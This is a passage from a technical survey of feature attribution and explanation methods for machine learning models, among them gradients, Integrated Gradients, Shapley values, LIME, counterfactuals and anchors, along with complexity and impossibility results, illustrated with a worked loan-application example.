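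A gradient needs no baseline, but each slope depends on the units of its input. The gradient is also exact only within one linear region, which can be tiny, as in the tent network. It can even be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

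*Occlusion* measures how much the output drops when one input changes to its baseline value and the others stay the same. With a baseline of (0, 0), replacing the stated income gives f(0, 0.3) = 0.3, so its score is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Replacing the recorded income gives f(0.8, 0) = 0.8, so its score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The scores add up to −0.1, although the output is 0.5 higher than at the baseline. Occlusion never changes both inputs together, so it cannot account for the whole difference when inputs interact.

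### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed *Integrated Gradients* to account for the whole difference. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α is the fraction of the way travelled. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). At each step, the change in f is the sum of each input's slope times its movement, and all the steps together take the output from f(x′) to f(x). Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

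The applicant's path starts at (0, 0) and runs through the points (0.8α, 0.3α). The stated income is higher at every point after the start, so the gradient at those points is (+1, −1). Multiplying by the distances 0.8 and 0.3 gives scores of (+0.8, −0.3), which add up to 0.5. The gradient is undefined at the start, where the two incomes are equal, but a single point does not affect the integral. More generally, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the scores for a ReLU network agree with those for smoothed approximations to it.

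Sundararajan and colleagues also require two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Some methods that pass credit back layer by layer, such as DeepLIFT, can violate this. The requirement is reasonable for describing what the output depends on, but it guarantees that the scores contain no information about the mechanism.

Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a baseline and accept a straight path from it to the input. Scores computed along other paths add up to the same total but divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. Their proof does not rule out averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do.

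### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose the path from (0, 0) changes one income at a time. The credit then depends on the order.

| Order | Credit for stated income | Credit for recorded income |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income first | 0.8 − 0 = +0.8 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 |
| Recorded income first | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | 0.3 − 0 = +0.3 |
| Average | +0.5 | 0 |

The averages are the *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. The method requires a *value function* v(S), which gives the output when only the inputs in a set S are present. In this example, absent inputs take their baseline values. With n inputs, the score of input i is

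φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The recorded income gets zero because its two effects cancel. Adding it creates a gap of 0.3 when the stated income is 0, but narrows the gap by 0.3 when the stated income is 0.8. The effects cancel in the same way for every applicant who states more than the record shows. A reader who took the zero to mean "unused" would conclude that the lender ignores official records, when the network's whole purpose is to check them.

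Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total, interchangeable inputs must get equal scores, an input that never changes v must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two games must be the sums of their scores. The formula is unique because any v can be written as a sum of parts, each of which adds a fixed amount once all members of some group are present, and the conditions force each part to be split equally among the members of its group. The income example has three parts: +0.8 for the stated income, +0.3 for the recorded income, and −0.6 when both are present. Each income gets −0.3 from the joint part, which leaves +0.5 for the stated income and 0 for the recorded income. These scores include the interaction but don't show it separately.

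*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this result to a broad class of explanation methods and introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It proved that, within this class, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: they match the model's output exactly, give absent inputs no credit, and never lower an input's score when a change to the model increases that input's contribution. The proof takes the value function as given, so it does not determine how to represent an absent input.

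### Why the scores differ

The four attributions are all correct by their own definitions.

| Method, with baseline (0, 0) where needed | Stated income | Recorded income | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −1 | Effect of a tiny change, per unit |
| Occlusion | +0.2 | −0.3 | Effect of resetting this input alone |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.8 | −0.3 | Slopes added up along a straight line |
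| Shapley values | +0.5 | 0 | Average effect over all orders of adding inputs |

Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. The researchers say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

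If the baseline is instead (0.5, 0.5), an applicant with a middling income and a matching record, Integrated Gradients moves the stated income up by 0.3 and the recorded income down by 0.2. The gradient is still (+1, −1), so the scores are 0.3 × 1 = +0.3 and −0.2 × −1 = +0.2. The recorded income counted against the flag with the first baseline but counts towards it with the second, even though the network and the applicant are the same.

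Occlusion and Shapley values also give (+0.3, +0.2) from this baseline. Every point they evaluate has a stated income at least as high as the recorded one, so the same linear formula applies throughout. From (0, 0), they also evaluate the point (0, 0.3), where the other ReLU unit is on. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. That seems slightly too strict, because if these three methods disagree from the same baseline, the network cannot be linear over the range between the baseline and the input.

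Sundararajan and colleagues give the usual advice, which is to choose a baseline for which the output is near zero. This doesn't identify a single baseline in this network, because every matching pair of incomes gives an output of exactly zero. A baseline of (0.3, 0.3) gives all the credit to the stated income, (0.8, 0.8) gives it all to the recorded income, and the matching pairs in between split the credit in every possible proportion. A lender could reasonably choose (0.3, 0.3) to ask why this applicant differs from an honest applicant with the same record. The scores then have a clear meaning, but only for a reader who knows the baseline.

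### Filling in absent inputs

Many users average over past cases to avoid relying on one baseline. They can do this in two ways, which give different answers when inputs are correlated.

An *interventional* (or marginal) value function keeps the present inputs fixed and draws the absent ones from the whole population, regardless of the present values. A *conditional* (or observational) value function averages only over cases that share the present values:

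v(S) = average of f(X), given that the inputs in S have their actual values.

Suppose 80% of past applicants had an income of 0.3 and 20% had an income of 0.8, and the stated and recorded incomes matched in all but a negligible number of cases.

| Value function | Only stated income known | Only recorded income known | Both known | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 | (+0.4, +0.1) |
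| Conditional | about 0 | about 0 | 0.5 | about (+0.25, +0.25) |

The interventional version gives the stated income more credit because 0.8 is the less common value. The conditional version splits the credit equally because neither income alone gives any reason to expect a gap. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but simplified the calculation with an approximation that treats the inputs as independent, which helped create the confusion between the two versions.

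Critics object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur. A network's outputs on such inputs may be arbitrary, because the training data did not constrain them. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming features are independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability.

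The objection to the conditional version is that it can credit an input the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates this with a model f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1 half the time and x₂ agrees with it 90% of the time, the conditional scores at (1, 1) are +0.3 for x₁ and +0.2 for x₂. The interventional scores are +0.5 and 0.

Such credit can still be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which a lender discriminates through a proxy such as an applicant's neighbourhood. A conditional score for ethnicity could reveal this discrimination even if ethnicity is not an input to the model.

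Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by their Shapley values, and set the top inputs to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because the model was linear in the log odds of default. In such a model, an input's interventional score equals its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the log odds change when the input moves to the average.

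In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. The choice of model was part of the problem, since interventional scores were more useful with a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

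The interventional version is the better choice for explaining why a model gave a prediction, because an input that the model never uses cannot be part of the explanation. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, apply this version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). But users should check whether the scores depend on combinations of inputs that never occur. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one variant the clearest, although it draws every absent input separately, which creates even more impossible combinations. As a compromise, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) suggests splitting each score to show both the effect of the model and the effect of the correlations.

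### The cost of Shapley values

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a value for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have 1,048,576. If each subset's value is an average over 100 past applicants, explaining one prediction from 20 inputs takes about 105 million model runs. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs.

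The simplest approximation is to sample random orders instead of using all of them. The typical error halves each time the number of orders quadruples. *KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a linear formula φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ to the values of sampled subsets, where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula must be exact for the empty set and the full set. A subset of size s, where s is between 1 and n − 1, has the weight

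(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)].

In the income example with baseline (0, 0), this means φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.5. Within that constraint, φ₁ must be as close as possible to 0.8 and φ₂ to 0.3, with equal weight. The best compromise is φ₁ = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0, as before.

Other methods use the structure of one type of model. *TreeSHAP* gives exact values for a collection of decision trees in time proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) gives nearly exact values for models built from products of single-input functions.

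No comparable shortcut exists for deep networks in general. One option, GradientSHAP, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, but its results can differ from the Shapley values no matter how many samples it uses. With (0, 0) as the only baseline, it gives (+0.8, −0.3) for the two incomes, while the Shapley values are (+0.5, 0).

Conditional values are harder still, because they require estimating how the inputs depend on one another. If only one past applicant stated an income of exactly 0.8, a simple average over matching cases would include only that person. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional scores are highly sensitive to such gaps in the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to fill these gaps with networks pretrained on many different tables.

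### Local and global surrogate models

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates an unreadable one. The best-known local method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced to show how a model behaves near one input. LIME creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g that minimises

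Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

Here z is an altered copy of x, D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is larger for copies closer to x. The term Ω(g) penalises the complexity of g, which is usually a linear formula limited to a few inputs. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The user must choose the distance, the width and how to alter the copies. In the income example, if all the copies are within 0.2 of the applicant's values, the stated income is higher than the record in every copy, so the linear fit is perfect and its coefficients are (+1, −1). If the copies instead cover the whole square evenly with equal weight, the best linear fit is the constant 1/3, with both coefficients zero. High stated incomes produce large gaps when the record is low, but low stated incomes do so equally often when the record is high, so the gap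 has no overall linear trend.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input. They suggest measuring and reporting how well g fits the copies. This would show that the constant formula fails, because it explains none of the variation. But a good fit does not show how far from the input the formula still holds. The copies are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

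A *global surrogate* imitates the model's overall behavior. The user collects the model's predictions on a large set of inputs and trains a small decision tree or a short set of rules to reproduce them. The user chooses the type of surrogate and the inputs on which it must match the model.

The income network is hard for an ordinary decision tree to imitate. Each split compares one income with a fixed number, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal boundary x₁ − x₂ = 0.4 with a staircase of horizontal and vertical steps. The average agreement between a surrogate and the network can also be misleading. If the network flags 2% of applicants, a surrogate that never flags anyone agrees with it 98% of the time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) warn in *Anchors* that global surrogates can lead people to wrong conclusions because it is unclear when the simple model is faithful.

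### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. If the record had shown an income just over 0.4 instead of 0.3, the gap would have been below 0.4 and the lender would not have flagged the application. An applicant whose record is out of date can use this to check whether the error affected the decision.

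*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns this into a search for an input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The recommended distance adds up the absolute changes after dividing each by a typical deviation for that input, which tends to leave most inputs unchanged.

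Even with two incomes, the "smallest" change depends on the distance the user chooses. Lowering the stated income by just over 0.1 works as well as raising the recorded one by the same amount. If the distance is the sum of squared changes, the nearest solution is to lower the stated income and raise the recorded one by just over 0.05 each. The applicant could be given any of these three changes.

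The 2017 paper shows the same effect in a network with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The search was for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. Of the two students below, the first is white and had an above-average predicted grade, and the second is black and had a below-average one.

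| Distance | Student with grade average 3.7 and exam score 48.0 | Student with grade average 3.3 and exam score 28.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | −1.6 and 45.9 | 5.3 and 28.9, race changed to white |
| Squared changes, scaled by each input's spread | 3.5 and 33.1 | 3.4 and 33.4, race changed to white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by typical deviation | 3.7 and 32.4 | 3.3 and 33.5, race changed to white |

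The first distance produces a negative grade average because it counts a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point. The second student's results also show that the network used race. Race is unchanged in the first student's results, but it may still have mattered, because a counterfactual describes only one of the ways to change a prediction.

The method also assumes that each input can change while the others stay the same. The 2017 paper defends this as suitable for checking a person's data for errors. It is less suitable for advice, since someone who changes jobs to raise their income may also change how long they have been with their employer.

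### Sufficient reasons and Anchors

A *sufficient reason* is a set of the input's own values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, where the guarantee fails if any value is removed from the set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives the formal definition and proves that every decision has at least one. A stated income of 0.8 does not guarantee a flag, because the recorded income could also be 0.8, and a recorded income of 0.3 does not guarantee one, because the applicant could have stated 0.3. Only the two values together are sufficient, so the recorded income is essential to the guarantee even though its Shapley value from the baseline (0, 0) was zero.

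A decision can have several sufficient reasons. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes an applicant whom a university's model rejects. A failed essay and a failed interview are together enough for rejection. So is the combination of a failed interview, a medium grade average and an admissions test score below 1450. Both reasons include the failed interview, so neither would guarantee rejection for an applicant who passed it.

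The user must decide which inputs count as possible. If nobody with a stated income of 0.8 could have a recorded income above 0.4, the stated income alone would be a sufficient reason. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that ruling out impossible combinations can make reasons shorter. With many inputs, a sufficient reason may still be too long to understand.

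*Anchors*, the method from Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 paper, replaces the guarantee with a high probability. An anchor is a rule that is true of the input and satisfies

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule) ≥ τ,

where z is a random input, f stands for the model's decision, and the paper sets τ to 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's *precision*. Among rules that are precise enough, the method prefers those with high *coverage*, meaning that they apply to a larger share of inputs.

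The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it runs the model on random inputs that satisfy each candidate rule, with more runs for the rules whose precision is hardest to tell apart, and keeps the most precise rule. It stops when the rule's precision is at least τ with high confidence. For a collection of 400 trees trained on LendingClub data, one rule it found was that a credit score of 649 or less leads the model to predict a bad loan.

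The user must choose τ and the distribution of random inputs. As the Alan Turing Institute notes, someone must also divide continuous inputs into bins, which can create arbitrary thresholds. Suppose the random incomes are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. With bins 0.25 wide, the narrowest rule for the flagged applicant is a stated income between 0.75 and 1 and a recorded income between 0.25 and 0.5. The network flags only 82% of such cases, so no anchor exists at the 95% level. With bins 0.1 wide, the network flags every case with a stated income between 0.8 and 0.9 and a recorded income between 0.3 and 0.4, but this rule covers just 1% of inputs.

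## What has been proved about the limits of explanation

The methods in the previous section often disagree because they answer different questions. Even when a user settles on one question, the answer may take too long to compute, or the user may draw a conclusion that a correct score does not support. Researchers have proved theorems about both problems. Nearly all of these theorems concern how a model's output depends on its inputs, not the steps by which the model computes it.

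### How hard explanations are to compute

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem takes *polynomial time* if some method always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, which usually makes it manageable. The results below involve four classes of problem that are probably harder:

- NP: yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution makes a "yes" quick to check.
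- coNP: yes-or-no problems in which a counterexample makes a "no" quick to check.
- Σ₂ᵖ: yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" would be quick to check with a proposed solution and instant answers to problems in NP.
- #P: problems that ask how many solutions there are, where each solution is quick to check.

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that complete problems for these classes cannot be solved in polynomial time, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved either claim.

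*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three types of model whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1: perceptrons, decision diagrams and ReLU networks. A *perceptron* is a linear model with a threshold. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart of tests on single inputs, in which no path tests the same input twice; decision trees are a special case. The paper examines how hard it is to find the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip a decision, and how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for the decision. It also examines how hard it is, when some inputs are unknown, to count the ways of filling them in that lead to an output of 1.

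| Problem | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking whether given values are sufficient | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting the ways to get an output of 1 | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

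Sorting the inputs by weight solves the first two problems for a perceptron. Suppose a lender flags applicants with at least 3 points, and gives 3 points for missed payments, 2 for a lost job and 1 for a recent move. An applicant with all three has 6 points. Removing the largest items first gives the smallest change that avoids the flag. Without the missed payments, the applicant still has 3 points and is flagged. Removing the lost job as well leaves 1 point, so the smallest change involves two inputs. Keeping the largest items first gives the smallest sufficient reason, which here is missed payments alone, because their 3 points guarantee the flag.

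Sorting does not help with counting, because the number of combinations that reach the threshold depends on how all the weights add up. A fast method can approximate this count to any desired accuracy for a perceptron, but under standard assumptions no fast method can do so for networks.

A person can follow an input's path through a decision tree, and the values tested along that path are a sufficient reason for the prediction. A smaller sufficient reason may exist that does not follow the path, and finding the smallest is NP-complete even for a tree. This problem is harder for trees than for linear models, but another is easier, so these results don't rank one kind of model above the other.

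### Why networks are harder

Networks are harder because ReLU units can act as logic gates. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the first section is an AND gate, since it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and ReLU(1 − x) is a NOT gate. A network can therefore represent any logical formula, so answering questions about networks can require solving known hard problems about formulas and graphs.

Barceló and colleagues used one of these, the vertex cover problem, to prove their result on smallest changes. A version of the argument fits in one formula. Suppose each input records whether a town has a camera at a particular street corner, and a network computes

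f(x) = ReLU(1 − Σ ReLU(1 − xₐ − x_b)),

where the sum runs over all streets and a and b are the corners at the two ends of a street. Each inner unit outputs 1 if its street has no camera at either end, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore outputs 1 if every street has a camera and 0 if any street lacks one. In a town with no cameras, the smallest change that flips the output is the smallest set of corners that covers every street. Finding it is exactly the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

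Anyone can state in a sentence what this network computes and why it outputs 0 for a town without cameras, even though the smallest change that would flip the output may be very hard to find. Computational hardness is therefore different from opacity. Barceló and colleagues accept that their measure does not definitively capture interpretability, and present it as a way to test whether common beliefs about readable models have a mathematical counterpart.

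The difficulty of finding an explanation also depends on how the function is represented. If a network and a decision diagram compute the same function, each decision has the same sufficient reasons in both, and the same smallest change to the input would alter it. That change is easy to find from the diagram, but the diagram may be vastly larger than the network.

### Shallow and deep networks

The classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already this hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used *parameterized complexity*, which describes how the running time depends on the other quantities when one quantity is small. Here, that quantity is k, the number of inputs to change.

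The camera problem is manageable in this sense. A known method checks whether k cameras are enough in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the map. For ten cameras, this takes about a thousand times as long as reading the map, however big the town is. Researchers believe no comparable method exists for finding k corners with a street between every two of them.

Problems of the second type form a hierarchy of levels, which are related to the depth of logic circuits. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the smallest-change problem is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The problem is therefore at level 10 or below for 6-layer networks (t = 1) and at level 11 or above for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If each level is strictly harder than the one below, then 36-layer networks are harder to explain in this sense than 6-layer ones.

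This is limited evidence that depth itself increases the computation needed for explanation. Nobody has proved that the levels differ, the theorem applies only to networks whose weights have restricted precision, and the bounds are too loose to compare a network of 6 layers with one of 20.

### Additive models and interactions

Small sufficient reasons are hard to find more because inputs interact than because models are deep. The evidence comes from *neural additive models*, which are additive models that compute each input's curve with a separate small network.

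*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a *verifier* to find smallest sufficient reasons for these models. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given range. This problem is NP-hard in general, but verifiers have become fast enough for small networks. The paper defines sufficiency locally, letting inputs outside the reason vary only within a set distance of their actual values.

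Suppose a lender approves scores at or above a threshold, and an applicant's score is 5 points above it. Changes within the permitted range could lower the score by up to 4 points for income, 2 for debt, 2 for age and 1 for time at the current address. The model has no interactions between inputs, so these losses add up.

A common search goes through the inputs in a fixed order and drops each one from the explanation if the approval is still guaranteed without it. If it starts with income, it uses up 4 of the 5 points, has to keep debt and age, and then drops the address. This leaves an explanation of debt and age, and dropping either would break the guarantee. If it starts with the smallest losses instead, it can drop the address, debt and age, which together use up exactly 5 points, so income alone is a sufficient explanation.

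The method of Bassan and colleagues narrows down the worst loss for each input until it can sort the inputs by that loss. It then finds the cut-off in the sorted list by repeated halving. The number of queries grows at most linearly with the size of the model, whereas a general network can require exponentially many. On a breast cancer data set, the explanations contained 4.0 inputs on average, compared with 16.6 for the fixed-order search, and took 36 seconds instead of 635. On the HELOC credit data set, they contained 5.6 inputs instead of 15.6 but took about twice as long.

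People usually read a neural additive model by plotting each curve from sample points. To test how reliable this is, the researchers replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The verifier then confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit data set and 25% on HELOC. Sampling can miss a narrow dip in a curve, so even a model with one plot per input can mislead someone who relies on the plots for a guarantee.

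Additive models lose their advantage once inputs interact, even in small groups. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models that add up terms with several inputs each. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for these models, as hard as it is for unrestricted networks, even if the number of inputs per term has a fixed limit.

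Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and a score f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃). The decision is "yes" if the score is at least 0. Do x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1 guarantee the decision, whatever the value of x₂?

| Value of x₂ | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 in both cases, so x₁ and x₃ are sufficient. But each term's worst value is −2, and adding these gives −4, which would suggest that x₁ and x₃ are not sufficient. The two worst values cannot occur together because they need different values of x₂. In an additive model, a program can work out each term's worst case separately. With interactions, it has to consider which values are possible together, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

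Refaeli and colleagues found two ways to make the problem manageable again. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency, which treats each term as if it had its own copy of every input. This definition rejects the explanation in the example, because −4 is below 0. Explanations that pass the stricter test are also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but may be larger than necessary.

The other way requires a model in which the inputs fall into small groups, with no interactions between groups. A program can then treat each group as a single term and find the true smallest sufficient reason with a linear number of queries. In tests on models with pairwise interactions, the explanations were smaller on average than those from two fixed-order searches on all nine tabular data sets. On HELOC, they contained 21% of the inputs, compared with 55% for the better of the two searches, and each took about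 12 minutes to compute. With the stricter definition, the explanations were the smallest on only four of the nine data sets. In a further test on bicycle rentals, the group method solved every case with interactions among up to three inputs but did much worse with four.

### Other sources of hardness

Combining very simple models can also make explanation hard. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that an ensemble of just two linear models is hard to explain, for every type of explanation they considered.

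For example, suppose one linear model approves applicants whose points total at least 100, another approves those whose points total at most 100, and the lender requires both approvals. An applicant then passes only with exactly 100 points. Deciding whether any combination of items adds up to exactly 100 is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when the number of items and the target can be large. For ensembles of a few decision trees, however, the same researchers showed that several types of explanation can be computed in polynomial time.

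The difficulty of computing an explanation also depends on the form of the inputs and outputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural additive model's prediction is at least coNP-hard when the inputs are continuous, but takes polynomial time when each input has only a few possible values, because a program can try them one input at a time. Dividing inputs into bins, which many developers of additive models already do, can therefore make explanations faster to compute. General networks do not become easier to explain in this way when their inputs have only a few values.

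A similar contrast holds for Shapley values when the inputs are independent. In an additive model that outputs a raw score, an input's Shapley value is its term minus that term's average, which is easy to calculate if the input has only a few possible values. If the model instead outputs a yes-or-no decision, the calculation becomes #P-complete. The threshold makes the inputs interact, because the effect of one input now depends on how close the others have brought the score to the cut-off.

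Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extended complexity analysis to *circuit discovery*, the search for the part of a network that produces some behaviour. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that finding smallest sufficient reasons is difficult even in networks with a single hidden layer.

### What attribution scores leave undetermined

Even exact attribution scores can fail to answer a user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score.

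Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

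Suppose the user applies some rule to the attribution scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with income near the applicant's value. The rule's *specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all the models whose output rises. Its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all the models whose output falls. A perfect rule would have a value of 1 for both, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. The theorem says that for every rule,

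specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No rule can therefore do better than guessing without looking at the model.

The proof relies on pairs of models that behave differently near the applicant but have the same attribution scores. For example, suppose income x runs from 0 to 1, the applicant's income is 0.8, and the baseline is 0. Compare

A(x) = 0.625x and B(x) = x − 1.5 ReLU(x − 0.6).

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the applicant's income, so completeness requires a score of +0.5 for income in both models. But if income rises from 0.8 to 0.9, A rises to about 0.56 and B falls to 0.45. A rule that outputs "falls" with probability p when the score is +0.5 does so for both models. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, which gives the inequality.

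Models that behave the same way near the applicant can also have different attribution scores. If B output 1 at the baseline instead of 0 but stayed the same for incomes above 0.6, the score would be −0.5, although nothing would have changed near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can occur with any score for that input.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

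The gradient at 0.8 distinguishes A from B, because it is +0.625 for A and −0.5 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. For larger changes, gradients can fail, as in the tent map example.

Some researchers make the inference that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The recorded income in the previous section had a Shapley value of zero but still mattered, so this inference can fail.

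### Experiments with ordinary networks

The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces misleading pairs like A and B. To investigate this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and explained predictions for 20 test examples per data set. Five of the data sets were tabular, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three contained images.

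They asked whether raising each input would lead to a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. To find the correct answers, they moved each input by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average values than with one of minimum values, but the researchers saw no way to know in advance which would be better. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but failed on many others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The researchers suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, which would make the slope at a point a better guide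 to what happens nearby.

Both questions concern the neighbourhood of an input, which favours methods that use only local information, so it is not very surprising that methods that compare the input with a distant baseline do badly. The experiments are still useful because people often use SHAP and Integrated Gradients to answer such questions, and because the results show that the problem is not confined to specially constructed functions.

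### Advice that changes abruptly

Another theorem concerns *recourse*, the changes a person could make to get a different decision. Many researchers want attribution scores to be *robust*, so that a small change in the input does not cause a large change in the scores. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that, in general, no attribution method can both be robust and always point to available recourse.

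An example with one input shows the conflict. Suppose a lender offers one loan for incomes below 0.3, another for incomes above 0.7, and none in between. Applicants can change their income by at most 0.25. An applicant at 0.4 can qualify only by earning less, so the score for income should be negative. An applicant at 0.6 can qualify only by earning more, so the score should be positive. If the score changes smoothly between them, it must be zero for someone in the middle. That person would get no advice, even though they could qualify for at least one of the loans.

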